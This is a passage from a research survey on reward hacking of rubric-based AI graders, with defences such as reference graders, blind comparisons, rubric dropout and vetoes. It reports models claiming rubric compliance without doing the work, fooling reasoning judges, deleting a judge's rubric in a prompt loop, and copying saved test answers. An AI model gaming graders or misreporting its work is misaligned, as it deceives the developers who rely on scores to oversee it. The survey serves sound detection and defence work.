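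A test before any training supports this. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and had the grader score them again. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, no more than an ordinary paraphrase changed it. This is better evidence of what raises or lowers the score than a correlation, because the edit was the only difference between the answers compared.

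Still, about two-thirds of the loss remained after grouping, so the sum can't be the whole explanation. Criteria that nobody wrote could account for much of the rest. The effect also depends on the kind of work. Appropriateness fell by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue but rose by 16.0 in writing. The judges also disagreed about whether training made the science answers worse overall. When they compared answers without a rubric, GPT-5.6-luna picked the untrained model's answer in 90.3% of pairs and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 1.2%.

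Rubric points can also make up for a wrong answer. *LongTraceRL* (2026) trained a model to answer questions from very long texts, with one reward for the right answer and another for meeting a rubric. In the recommended version, only correct answers could earn rubric points. When every answer could earn them, the average benchmark score fell from 59.0 to 57.1, and the model increasingly listed names from the text that looked like part of an answer. Its correctness and rubric scores were both lower, but its total reward was higher because wrong answers also earned rubric points.

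### Planting a bias in the grader

In ordinary training, nobody knows all of a grader's biases or when the generator begins to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting the biases themselves. In their test environment, CHERRL, one grader scores the answer against the rubric and another checks for a single irrelevant feature. The reward is

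$$\text{reward} = \text{rubric score} + 0.5\,b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. Because the researchers record the two parts separately, they can see when the bonus starts to drive the reward. They date the start of exploitation to the first step at which the average bonus is substantial and the feature is common in high-scoring answers.

They trained Qwen3-4B in eight runs, with four planted preferences on two sets of tasks:

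| Planted preference | Instruction following | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Warm or polite phrases | No exploitation | Step 68 |
| Particular words | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| A particular layout | Step 301 | No exploitation |
| Self-praise | Step 478 | Step 460 |

The timing seems to depend on whether the feature already goes with good work. In the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, the researchers compared the odds of finding the feature in successful and unsuccessful answers. The odds were about equal for polite phrases in medicine, but for self-praise they were only a little over half as high in successful answers. When the generator learns from a successful answer, it also learns any polite phrase in it, and it learns self-praise this way less often. This explanation rests on six runs, although the pattern held with larger and smaller bonuses.

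Once exploitation began, the share of answers with the feature usually rose by at least 40 percentage points in 100 steps. The layout spread more slowly, probably because it was harder to produce. When asked for it directly, Qwen3-4B got it right 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

Self-praise was the slowest bias to take hold, but it did the most damage. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, and training without a planted bias raised this to 47.4. With the bonus for polite phrases the score was 43.2, and with the bonus for self-praise it was 36.1, well below where the model started. On an instruction-following test, self-praise lowered the score from 31.7 to 23.7. Yet on Arena-Hard, where a judge model compares pairs of answers, the model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 10.5, slightly above the 8.5 of the model trained without a bias.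 The researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard judge has some of the same biases that were planted in training.

They also tested whether an AI agent could find the starting point from the training records without seeing the separate scores. Their best agent compared early and late answers, guessed what the shortcut was, and then narrowed down the step at which it appeared. It detected all six cases and was off by 20 steps on average, mostly because of the gradual layout run. A simpler monitor that judged sampled steps one at a time missed three of the six, even when it could see the reward. A polite closing line looks harmless in a single answer, and the problem is visible only when the line spreads across many answers.

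CHERRL's setup is simpler than real training. It uses one small generator and one large, consistent bonus, whereas a real grader has many weaker biases that overlap. The step numbers therefore aren't a forecast for other systems.

### Answers that vouch for themselves

Self-praise can also raise a model's score when nobody has deliberately set up a reward for it. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, trained small models on science questions in two stages. First, a larger model used each rubric to write answers meant to score as high as possible, and the small models learned to imitate those answers. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the small models for their rubric scores, with Qwen3-32B as the grader.

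One question was to derive a formula in statistical physics. The trained model wrote that it had presented the derivation and that its answer was at least 7,000 words long, and added, "The response meets the rubric criteria." The grader gave it full marks. A model with a different first stage wrote out actual formulas and scored 0.648.

By step 600, a keyword search flagged claims of correctness in 3,082 of 4,096 answers, or about 75%. The researchers had the same grader rescore the flagged answers, this time telling it to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote the passage that met each criterion.

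| Scoring | Average score of all 4,096 answers |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.830 |
| After regrading | 0.422 |
| After a program also checked the quotations | 0.404 |

So the grader could often tell that the content was missing when told to look for it. Checking the quotations added little. The original scores had also become less useful for training. For 41% of the questions, all eight of the model's answers got full marks, so the rubric score could not separate the better ones from the rest.

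The different first stage might prevent the problem. In that version, the small model wrote its own answers and learned from the larger model's probabilities for each next token, instead of copying finished answers. After reinforcement learning, the search flagged only 1.7% of its answers, and regrading lowered its average from 0.894 to 0.889. The second figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the researchers regraded only flagged answers, and so few of those could hardly move the average. When GPT-4o-mini graded every answer to a separate set of questions under similar instructions, the two methods were closer, at 0.735 and 0.682 for the smaller model. (GPT-4o-mini was the weak grader in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, so it may have missed some of the difference.)

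The researchers suspect that the larger model's answers, written to score well, already contained some claims of compliance, and that reinforcement learning amplified them. But telling the larger model only to write a complete answer didn't solve the problem, because the small model eventually learned to write outlines. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it replied with instructions such as "provide a quantitative example" but didn't provide one. The grader gave this reply 30 points out of 30. Late in that run, regrading the suspected outlines lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

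### Fooling the stronger judge as well

A natural remedy is a grader that reasons before it gives a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, with GPT-OSS-120B as the reference judge. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict its 0-to-9 scores, some directly and others after written reasoning, and then used these models as graders in reinforcement learning.

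Every generator trained with a grader that didn't reason ended up exploiting it. The grader's scores approached the maximum while the reference judge's scores eventually fell. Larger graders only delayed the exploitation. Rubrics written by the reference judge didn't prevent it, though they raised the largest grader's agreement with that judge from 87.8 to 89.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect.

With reasoning graders, the reference judge's scores kept rising too, but Liu and colleagues found that the model trained from Llama-3.1-8B had learned to leave the task undone and add text that led the judge to treat its response as correct. All 100 of the answers they inspected did this. They rewrote the judge's instructions several times to warn about the trick, but the trick still worked.

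The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from another model, this small model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just behind OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). It scored only 39.1% on the hard prompts section, and the models trained from two Qwen generators didn't reach the same level. A later version, trained with a grader that compared pairs of answers, scored 86.2% on the hard prompts, almost the same as o3.

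Graders' agreement with the reference judge on ordinary answers did little to predict these training results. The best grader without reasoning or rubrics scored 87.8 on agreement and the best reasoning grader scored 89.3, yet they led to very different results in training. A calibration set of ordinary work can't show how a grader will handle answers that a generator has learned to tailor to it.

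The reasoning graders had learned by imitating the reference judge's reasoning. When Liu and colleagues left that step out, the generators still exploited the graders but no longer fooled the reference judge. The imitation may have passed on the judge's weaknesses along with its standards, so a trick that worked on the grader also worked on the judge. If so, a reference judge should have no part in training the grader. That wouldn't have been enough here, because the trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. People exposed the trick by reading the answers, and anyone who read a few would have seen that the model hadn't done what the user asked.

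## When a running agent revises toward a rubric

The models in the previous section needed dozens or hundreds of training steps to learn reward hacking. An agent in a revision loop may get only five rounds, but it can read the grader's feedback and often the criteria. Researchers call reward hacking in such a loop "in-context reward hacking." The risk matters because this kind of revision is now common. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes it as a way to improve output without training.

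### College essays and GPT-3.5

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had a model rewrite 23 human-written college application essays five times each. Before each rewrite, a judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes. The judge was the same model with different instructions, and both roles used a rubric with four items: conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style. The researchers also hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to score the essays on the same rubric. Three people rated each version, and nobody saw two versions from the same series of rewrites.

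With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose and stayed high, while the human scores levelled off and then fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for conventions.

The researchers also varied whether the judge and the author could see one earlier round or three. When both saw the same number of rounds, the judge's scores were well above the human scores, and the gap was wider with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was not statistically significant.

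Pan, He and colleagues suspect that a shared history led both roles to misread the rubric in the same way, so that the author wrote essays the judge would overrate. But in their experiment, another copy of the model scored each essay without any history, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. If the essays had exploited a weakness in GPT-3.5, that copy should have overrated them too. It seems more likely that the history misled the judge, which had asked for changes and then saw the author make them. This doesn't explain why the gap closed when the judge saw more rounds than the author, though with 23 essays per setting, some of that pattern could be chance. Under either explanation, grading each version in a new session is an easy precaution.

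GPT-4 showed less of the problem. Its judge still scored generously, but the human scores eventually rose too. Both models are long out of date. The author also had the rubric throughout, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing the criteria from the effect of answering feedback.

### What newer models do

No test of a 2025 or 2026 model shows conclusively what happens when a running agent revises toward a rubric. A conclusive test would need several rounds of revision, with and without the rubric in view, and human ratings of every version. Existing studies each cover part of this.

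Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) did the closest study, *LLM-REVal*, and have since updated it with newer models. They simulated peer review with 100 real submissions to a machine learning conference and papers that an agent wrote on the same topics. GPT-5.5 reviewed them all, and the agent used the reviews to revise any paper that scored below 6 out of 10, for up to six rounds. The revised papers scored higher, whether a person or the agent had written the original. In a small check, people found that the revisions had also improved the papers, especially the weaker ones.

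The score and the quality rose together in that case, but GPT-5.5's scores differed from human judgment in other ways. It scored agent-written papers above human papers on the same topics, while human reviewers showed no preference. It also kept giving low scores to some human-written papers that people considered valuable, on subjects such as risk and fairness, even after several revisions. The agent predicted its experimental results instead of running the experiments, so it could presumably have answered a request for more evidence with invented numbers.

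Two other studies show that models can go wrong within a session. In *Specification Self-Correction* (2025), models exploited a flaw in their instructions 50% to 70% of the time in creative writing and coding tasks, with no training to encourage it. *COBALT* (2026) gave models wrong test cases as feedback on correct programs, and even the latest models often changed their code to fit the tests.

The second result seems to conflict with Tanveer's experiment, in which the generator kept its answer after 15 of 18 false rejections. The kind of feedback may explain the difference. Tanveer's reviewer gave arguments in words, which a generator can disagree with. A coding agent has less reason to doubt a failed test, because it looks like a fact.

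*Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how many rounds of revision are useful. Six models wrote drafts, got a review based on a rubric, and revised. The loop stopped when a draft earned 90% of the rubric's points. If none did within five drafts, it returned the highest-scoring one. The models averaged between 0.7 and 2.5 revisions, and their scores on a writing benchmark generally rose. When the researchers varied the limit for two of the models, most of the gain came within three rounds, and scores improved little after five.

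However, a model gave all those benchmark scores, and no people rated the revised texts. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 0.838 out of 1 after revising toward criteria that people had curated, and 0.864 with criteria from a small model trained to write rubrics. The small model's criteria may have been better, or they may have been closer to what the benchmark's grader rewards.

### Fifteen rounds on a web page

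In an experiment at Anthropic, Rajasekaran tried a generator and an evaluator on web page design before using the pair to build whole applications. He gave both agents the same four criteria: design quality, originality, craft and functionality. Claude already did well on craft and functionality, so he gave more weight to the other two and penalised the generic look of much AI-made design. He calibrated the evaluator with example designs and detailed scores. The evaluator then opened each page in a browser, tried it out and wrote a critique. A run had 5 to 15 rounds and could take up to four hours.

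The first version was noticeably better than what Claude made without criteria. The evaluator hadn't given feedback yet, so the criteria must have helped simply as instructions.

The later rounds gave mixed results. Scores generally rose before levelling off, and Rajasekaran thought the later designs tended to be better overall. In one run, Claude spent nine rounds on a polished but predictable page for a Dutch art museum. In the tenth it threw the design out and built a 3D room with paintings on the walls and doorways leading to other galleries. He had never seen a leap like that from a single attempt. (He had told the generator to change direction whenever an approach wasn't working, so the feedback may not deserve all the credit.)

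But he regularly preferred a middle version to the last one, and the pages tended to get more complex as the generator responded to each critique. The wording of the criteria also had effects he hadn't expected. A phrase saying that the best designs are "museum quality" pushed the pages toward one look. Both agents had the phrase, so we can't tell whether the generator was following it as an instruction or learning from the evaluator's scores.

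This is one engineer's account of his own taste. He didn't have other people compare the versions blind, and he doesn't report how often he preferred an earlier one. Still, if the harness already saves every version, having a person choose among them takes almost no extra work.

### Loops that rewrite the prompt

Some developers use a grader to improve an agent's standing instructions instead of a single piece of work. One model does the task, a grader scores the results, and another model rewrites the instructions. If the score goes up, the loop keeps the new version.

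Vansh Wahi ran loops like this for months on contract review, legal compliance and code quality, and he describes what went wrong in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*. These were some of the failures:

| What the loop did | What the measurement showed | What had really happened |
|---|---|---|
| Had the agent explain its findings in stock phrases that the judge favoured | Explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0% | The agent was no more precise at identifying defects |
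| Replaced a judge's whole rubric with a placeholder | The judge's average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points | The judge had stopped giving ratings |
| Tuned a judge on 15 codebases | It matched 80% of the reference scores | It matched 51.9% on the full set of 54 |
| Changed an agent's instructions to agree with a wrong label | The agent agreed with the label | The agent had lost correct rules about tax clauses |

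The loop picked the version with the rubric deleted as the best because of how the software around the judge handled missing ratings. Without a rubric, the judge wrote prose with no ratings in it, and the software filled in a 3 out of 5 every time. The original judge had given many 4s and 5s, and a constant 3 was slightly closer to the experts' scores. Only a human audit caught the mistake.

The full-set figure of 51.9% understates the drop from 80%, because it includes the 15 codebases used for tuning. Those 15 had 12 matches and the full set of 54 had 28, which leaves 16 matches in the other 39 codebases, or 41%. Some of the drop could come from the labels, since engineers scored the 15 tuning codebases and a model calibrated to those engineers scored the rest.

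Some agents cheated even without a loop that rewarded it. In early runs, agents that could look through their working folders found saved answers from previous tests and copied them, scoring 100% on all six affected test sets. After Wahi removed this access, they scored between 35% and 89%.

The loops also produced real improvements. In the largest test, with 100 cases, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the cases used for revision and by 10.5 points on 19 cases that the rewriting model never saw. Across roughly 50 rounds of rewriting, automatic checks blocked or undid 13 changes. These results come from one author who used a single family of models, mostly ran each test once, and can't release the systems. They show that these failures happen but not how common they are.

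Biddulph and Carroll (2026) found the same kind of failure in a controlled experiment, reported in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*. They ran GEPA, a prompt-rewriting method, in three settings with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, the model had to solve a word puzzle and then list possible objections to its own answer. The grader also read the objections, so a model could expect a better score if it left them out. Across the three settings, the rewritten prompts generally raised the flawed reward and lowered the score for what the researchers really wanted.

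The new prompts usually spelled out the trick in plain language. When another model deleted those passages, cheating fell and real performance rose. A developer can't edit a trained model's weights this way. In the runs behind these reward figures, Biddulph and Carroll told the rewriting model to look for ways to exploit the reward, so loops without that instruction may find such tricks less often.

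### How this differs from training

| | Training | Revision in one session | Rewriting stored instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What favours a shortcut | The optimiser makes high-scoring behaviour more probable | The generator writes what the feedback seems to ask for | The loop keeps edits that raise the score |
| Number of attempts | Many thousands of scored answers | Usually 2 to 15 drafts | About five rounds per run in Wahi's loops |
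| How long the shortcut lasts | In every later session, inside the weights | Until the session ends, unless the harness saves it | In every later session, as text that people can read |

Training usually involves far more attempts than a short revision loop. In Biddulph and Carroll's settings, it took 20 to 160 times as many model calls as GEPA. A short loop is therefore less likely to find a rare flaw in the grader by chance. But a generator that can read the criteria doesn't need trial and error. Mahmoud and colleagues' untrained model, for example, scored far higher with the rubric in its prompt than it did after training with the weak grader.

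A small number of attempts also gives no protection if the grader overrates something the generator already does. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, shows this with an invented task that has five possible answers. Suppose a loop collects $n$ independent drafts and keeps the one with the highest score. If $F_i$ is the probability that a single draft scores no higher than answer $i$, and $F_{i-1}$ is the same for the answer ranked just below it, the loop returns answer $i$ with probability

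$$q_n(i) = F_i^{\,n} - F_{i-1}^{\,n}.$$

Wahi compares two flawed graders. One overrates two poor answers that the generator gives only 4% of the time. The other overrates a worthless answer that it gives half the time. His figures lead to these averages, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Drafts | Score, first grader | Quality, first grader | Score, second grader | Quality, second grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
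| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

With the first grader, choosing among eight drafts more than doubles the quality, and harm comes only with many more drafts. With the second, eight drafts are enough to ruin the result. Successive revisions aren't independent drafts, so these numbers don't apply to them directly, but a loop that returns its highest-scoring version selects in much the same way. For a short loop, the most important flaws to look for are therefore the generator's ordinary bad habits that the grader rewards, such as padding.

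### What to tell the generator

#### Showing the criteria

A generator can't reliably meet a requirement it doesn't know about, and Rajasekaran's first drafts suggest that criteria help even before any feedback. Zhao and colleagues found some support for this when they trained two small models to write with a rubric in view. Four experts scored the texts without knowing which model had written them. The smaller model's score rose from 0.546 to 0.708 and the larger one's from 0.592 to 0.741. The untrained models wrote without rubrics, so the training could account for much of the gain.

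The quality of the rubric seems to matter more than whether the model sees one. In the same study, a model trained on example texts without a rubric scored 0.725 on the benchmark. With rubrics that another model wrote in a single step, it scored 0.719. With rubrics made more carefully, by listing many possible criteria and then merging those that overlapped, it scored 0.816. The example texts also differed, because the researchers used each set of rubrics to choose them.

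The agent may do whatever earns the points with the least effort. A criterion is fairly safe to show the agent if the easiest way to meet it is to do the work properly. In the jacket example, it's fairly safe to tell the agent that its reply mustn't contradict the returns policy, because the only way to satisfy that while still answering the customer is to get the policy right. "Mentions the size guide" is riskier to show, since the agent can add a mention to any reply. It would be better to tell the agent that the customer needs a jacket that fits.

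Some criteria also contain the answer. For example, the grader needs to know that the last day for returns is 17 March, but if the agent has read this too, the criterion can't test whether the agent can work out the date. The agent's version should ask only for the last day for returns.

#### Hiding some or all of them

The generator can get useful feedback without seeing the rubric. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a judge read the rubric and an answer to a medical or scientific question, then picked one to three kinds of improvement from a fixed list of eight. In a separate call without the rubric, the judge turned those choices into concrete advice. After one revision, the average score from a stronger outside grader rose in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points.

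The study shows that feedback can convey much of what a rubric requires without its wording. It doesn't show that hiding the rubric improves the work, because the study had no comparison in which the generator could read it. The outside grader also used rubrics, so nobody checked the qualities that the rubrics left out.

Hiding the criteria isn't much protection by itself. Mahmoud and colleagues' models never saw a rubric and still learned to exploit the grader. In a revision loop, each finding also reveals more about the grader's criteria. Wahi's field report describes such a loop in his own safeguards. When a reviewing model rejected an edit, the rewriting model could see the earlier objections and try again up to three times. He admits that a version accepted on the third try may be a better edit or may just be better at satisfying the reviewer.

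A reasonable compromise is to show the generator everything the user would want it to know, but withhold the weights, the pass mark, the expected values and the grader's instructions. The developer can also keep a few criteria private, for qualities that any competent worker would aim for without being told, such as a clear main point. Those criteria should count only in the final check, because the grader would reveal them by mentioning them in its feedback.

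#### Letting the generator negotiate

A generator sometimes notices that a criterion is ambiguous or impossible to meet, so it makes sense to let it object. In *Specification Self-Correction*, models that had exploited flawed instructions criticised their own work and revised the instructions, which typically reduced the flaw by more than 90%. If the agents agree on a contract before coding starts, as Rajasekaran's did, the evaluator can object before the generator has work to defend.

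The generator may argue for criteria that are easier to meet. Wahi's deleted rubric is an extreme case of what can happen when a model is allowed to change the criteria and its changes are kept or discarded based only on the score. The generator and evaluator can also agree on a misreading of the request, and the evaluator will then approve work that follows it.

The generator should be free to ask for clarification and propose extra criteria, but a person who can see the user's original request should approve any change that removes or loosens a criterion. If no person is available, an evaluator in a new session can decide, provided it sees the original request and not the generator's arguments for the change. The criteria should then stay fixed until the work is finished. If the generator finds a real mistake in them before then, the developer can correct it and regrade all the saved versions,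 since scores from before and after the change aren't comparable.

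## Keeping the score tied to quality

An agent's score can keep rising after its work has stopped improving. To detect this, a developer needs at least one other measurement that the agent isn't working toward. Most of the evidence comes from training, where researchers can follow a score over hundreds of steps, but the same checks work on successive versions of a prompt or successive drafts in a loop.

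### Scoring the same work with two graders

The basic test is to have the working grader and a stronger grader from another developer score the same outputs at regular intervals. *Rubric Dropout* did this every 20 training steps, with GPT-4o-mini as the working grader and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference grader. Both scored answers to questions that weren't in the training data. The medical questions came from HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult HealthBench cases, and their grading criteria didn't appear in the training rubrics.

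With Qwen3-8B as the generator, the two medical scores rose together at first. The reference score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell to about 28% by step 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. In science, the reference score fell further, from 67.5% to about 46%.

A grader that is too generous by a fixed amount can't produce this pattern. If it adds 40 points to every score, its curve is 40 points too high but still rises and falls with the real quality. Constant error rates can't produce it either, if they are the same for every criterion. Let $Q$ be the share of criteria that the answers really meet, $a$ the share of unmet criteria that the grader wrongly accepts, and $f$ the share of met criteria that it wrongly rejects. Then

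$$\text{score} = (1-f)\,Q + a\,(1-Q) = a + JQ,$$

where $J = 1 - a - f$ is the measure used for the BOBA reviewers. As long as $J$ is above zero, the score falls whenever $Q$ falls. A grader that accepts half of all unmet criteria and rejects no met ones would give 65% when $Q$ is 30%, and 64% when $Q$ is 28%. The gap between two such graders can widen or narrow as quality changes, so its size proves little. It is the opposite movement that needs another explanation.

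The test can't show which grader went wrong. The working grader is the first one to suspect, because training pushes the generator toward its mistakes. But the reference grader might have started marking down good content because the style had changed. The two graders might also be good at judging different kinds of criteria, and the generator might have improved on one kind while getting worse on the other. The researchers therefore looked at the answers. Late in the science run, these were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every one hit the length limit, so a real decline in quality is much more likely.

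The test also misses any trick that fools both graders, because both scores then rise. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained a Llama model that learned such a trick, and people discovered it only by reading the answers.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, so using it to score 5% of the outputs roughly doubles the grading bill. Small falls in the reference score may be due to chance. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents that summarise clinical evidence, ranks one agent above another only if their scores differ by at least seven points and the difference is statistically significant. A developer can set a similar threshold for their own sample and return to the best saved version when the reference score falls by more than that. They can then use the exploitation rate from Mahmoud and colleagues to measure how much of the new credit is false. An agent that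 reads training logs, like the one Wang and colleagues tested, may help identify the shortcut.

### Checks that leave the rubric out

Two graders with the same rubric can agree perfectly and still miss whatever the rubric leaves out. A blind comparison can reveal these gaps. The developer collects answers to the same 100 requests from an earlier version of the agent and the current one, hides which is which, and asks a judge without the rubric which answer serves the user better. Mahmoud and colleagues used this method and found that judges who favoured the trained model when they had the rubric mostly favoured the untrained one when they didn't.

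With 100 pairs, two equally good versions will usually win between 40 and 60 comparisons each, so fewer than 40 wins for the current version is a warning that it may be worse. Judge models can favour whichever answer comes first, so each pair needs two calls, one in each order. Each model also has its own biases, so it makes sense to use two and have people decide when the models disagree.

Counting takes even less computation. A program can count words, headings and stock phrases with almost none, and a model can count factual claims and check a sample of them. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) reports that one trained model ended 133 of 541 answers with a summary or an assessment of its own work, up from 10 before training. In 56 of them, it explicitly claimed to have followed the instructions, up from 1. A jump in these counts is a reason to read the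 answers, but it doesn't show that they got worse, because a longer answer can be a better one.

How many answers to read depends on how common the problem is. If a pattern appears in a share $p$ of the answers, a random sample of $n$ will include it with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

A sample of ten answers has a 94% chance of including at least one example of a pattern as common as those closing summaries. For a pattern in 5% of answers, a 95% chance requires 59 answers. Some of the highest-scoring answers belong in the sample too, because answers that use a successful trick tend to score high.

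People should judge the work before they see its scores. In the validation planned for *EvidenceAgentBench*, physicians will grade answers without knowing which model wrote them or what the model graders decided. They will also say whether they had already read the benchmark's report.

### Scoring on a random part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* removes a random share of the criteria at each training step, always leaving at least three. All answers to the same question are graded on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A template that satisfies the "well-organized" criterion gets no credit for it on steps when that criterion is missing. The change takes one line of code and no extra grading calls.

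The table gives Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model. "Late" means the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria removed | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

The seven-point gain in science is the largest in the study, but with half the criteria removed, the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points under the full rubric. Stopping training at the right time helps far more. A developer who trained on the full rubric and kept the best version would have scored 67.5% in science, ten points above the late average with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful to someone who can't tell when to stop. Removing 60% of the criteria was too much,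 leaving the late medical score half a point lower than with the full rubric.

The smaller gains could be luck, since the researchers ran almost every setting only once. They did repeat the medical run in which the 4-billion-parameter model trained with half its criteria removed. It scored 26.2% the first time and 23.1% the second. The same model trained on the full rubric scored 23.2%, so the gain disappeared in the repeat. The seven-point gain in science is harder to attribute to luck, but it also comes from one run per setting, scored by a model.

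Repetition in the rubric weakens the method. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only one time in eight. The researchers therefore tried removing similar criteria together, which raised the late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8 is doubtful because it comes from the later of two pairs of runs, and in the earlier pair, removing similar criteria together lowered the score by 1.1 points.

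### Penalties the agent can't offset

Dropout doesn't correct a bad criterion or supply a missing one. RubricArmor attacks a rubric and repairs such defects before training begins, so a developer can use both. *PReMISE* (2026) includes a similar test of a finished rubric, in which an attacker reads the criteria and looks for answers that score well but fail on what a criterion is meant to measure.

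The obvious fix is to add criteria that penalise faults, but *Rubricon* (2026), a system for writing and refining rubrics, flags most such criteria as shallow because an answer with no content passes them. Instead of "Does not fabricate data", it recommends a criterion that requires the specific values given in the prompt. This better tests whether the agent did the work, but an answer could use every supplied value and still invent others. Rubricon's objection is also much weaker if faults subtract points, as they do on HealthBench.

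Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, measured how long general penalties for gaming help. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on requests from real users, then had Gemini 3 Pro compare the model's answers with GPT-4.1's on 300 other requests. With a fixed rubric, the model's win rate peaked near step 100 and then fell. Adding two general criteria that penalize gaming delayed the decline until about step 220.

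A penalty also has to be large enough that the generator can't earn the points back elsewhere, as it can when the penalty is only one item in an average. Li and colleagues therefore used a veto, which reduced the whole reward to zero if the response violated any anti-gaming criterion. In an otherwise identical setup, the veto raised the score on InfoBench, a test of instruction following, from 80.8 to 82.9. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses a milder version, in which a fault listed for a group of criteria cancels only that group's credit.

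Another way is to give correct answers a lot of weight in the score. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), every rubric had at least one heavily weighted criterion for the correct final answer, which limited the points an answer could gain from formatting tricks and keywords. Fewer than 2% of the answers exploited the rubric, mostly early in training, but there is no comparison figure for rubrics without this criterion.

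In the jacket example, the lengthened reply with two false promises scored 90% under the rubric made up mostly of presence criteria. With a veto on contradicting the returns policy, it would score zero. But a veto also magnifies the grader's mistakes, because one wrong verdict gives a good answer a zero. Vetoes are best reserved for serious faults that the grader identified reliably in calibration.

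### Rubrics that change during training

A generator can also find a shortcut that no existing criterion covers. Three systems try to catch new shortcuts by revising the rubric during training.

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter research agent using criteria that changed during training. GPT-4.1 wrote the first criteria using web search results. During training, it read several of the agent's answers to each question and added criteria that rewarded useful new material and penalized bad habits, such as copying sources word for word to improve the citation score. The software deleted any criterion on which all the answers scored the same and kept those that separated the answers most.

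Without these revisions, the average score over three benchmarks was up to two points lower, and the gap grew as training continued. Model graders produced the scores using rubrics that people had written or checked. Shao and colleagues also found that a higher training reward didn't necessarily mean a higher benchmark score, so a changing rubric still needs an outside check. Another weakness is that their selection rule deletes the criterion against copying if every answer copies its sources, because the criterion then no longer separates the answers.

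*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained the rubric writer along with the generator. The rubric writer earned rewards for criteria that distinguished between the answers, covered different qualities, resembled a reference rubric and led to better revisions. On HealthBench-Hard, the 8-billion-parameter generator earned 42.3% of the available points, compared with 38.3% when trained on fixed reference rubrics. The 4-billion-parameter generator earned 36.6%, compared with 27.8% when trained on fixed rubrics.

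But DeepSeek-V3.2 was the grader in both training and evaluation, so some of the gain may reflect skill at satisfying that grader. Part of the gain also did not come from training the rubric writer, since a version with a frozen writer beat the fixed rubrics too. Each experiment ran only once.

The results were less encouraging when the rubric writer had no reference rubrics to follow. The 4-billion-parameter generator's score on HealthBench-Hard still rose from 22.5% to 34.0%, but its score fell from 56.0% to 41.7% on another medical benchmark and from 47.8% to 34.5% on a test of following constraints. Training on fixed rubrics caused similar falls. A changing rubric can evidently become as poor a measure of general quality as a fixed one, unless something outside the training loop constrains it.

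In CARE, GPT-4.1 writes a good answer to each request in advance, and this answer serves as a reference outside the loop. At every step, another model compares the generator's highest-scoring answer with the reference. If the generator has exploited a criterion, the model rewrites the criterion or adds a veto. Otherwise, it turns the most important difference in quality into a sharper criterion. For example, when a user asked for a sports broadcast script, the rubric required only that the output be a script. The generator returned Python code, so the new criterion required a broadcast script.

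In three separate runs, the win rate against GPT-4.1 rose from 24% at step 100 to 45% at step 300. Against Qwen3-8B-Thinking, which was not used in training, it rose from 30% to 69%. People audited 200 of the decisions about gaming and agreed with 99.1% of the judgments. Without GPT-4.1's answers for comparison, agreement was 67.1%.

This evidence is better than the evidence for the other two systems because it includes repeated runs and human checks. But the people checked decisions about the rubric rather than the final answers. Gemini 3 Pro judged the comparisons with GPT-4.1, and it had also helped select the GPT-4.1 answers used in training. The method makes each training step 41% longer and needs a good answer for every request.

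Changing the rubric makes old and new scores hard to compare. A developer who changes the rubric should keep a fixed set of tasks with an unchanged rubric, and record which versions produced each score. *EvidenceAgentBench* records with every result the grader model, its settings, and the versions of the prompt, scoring program and rubric.

### Graders that gather evidence

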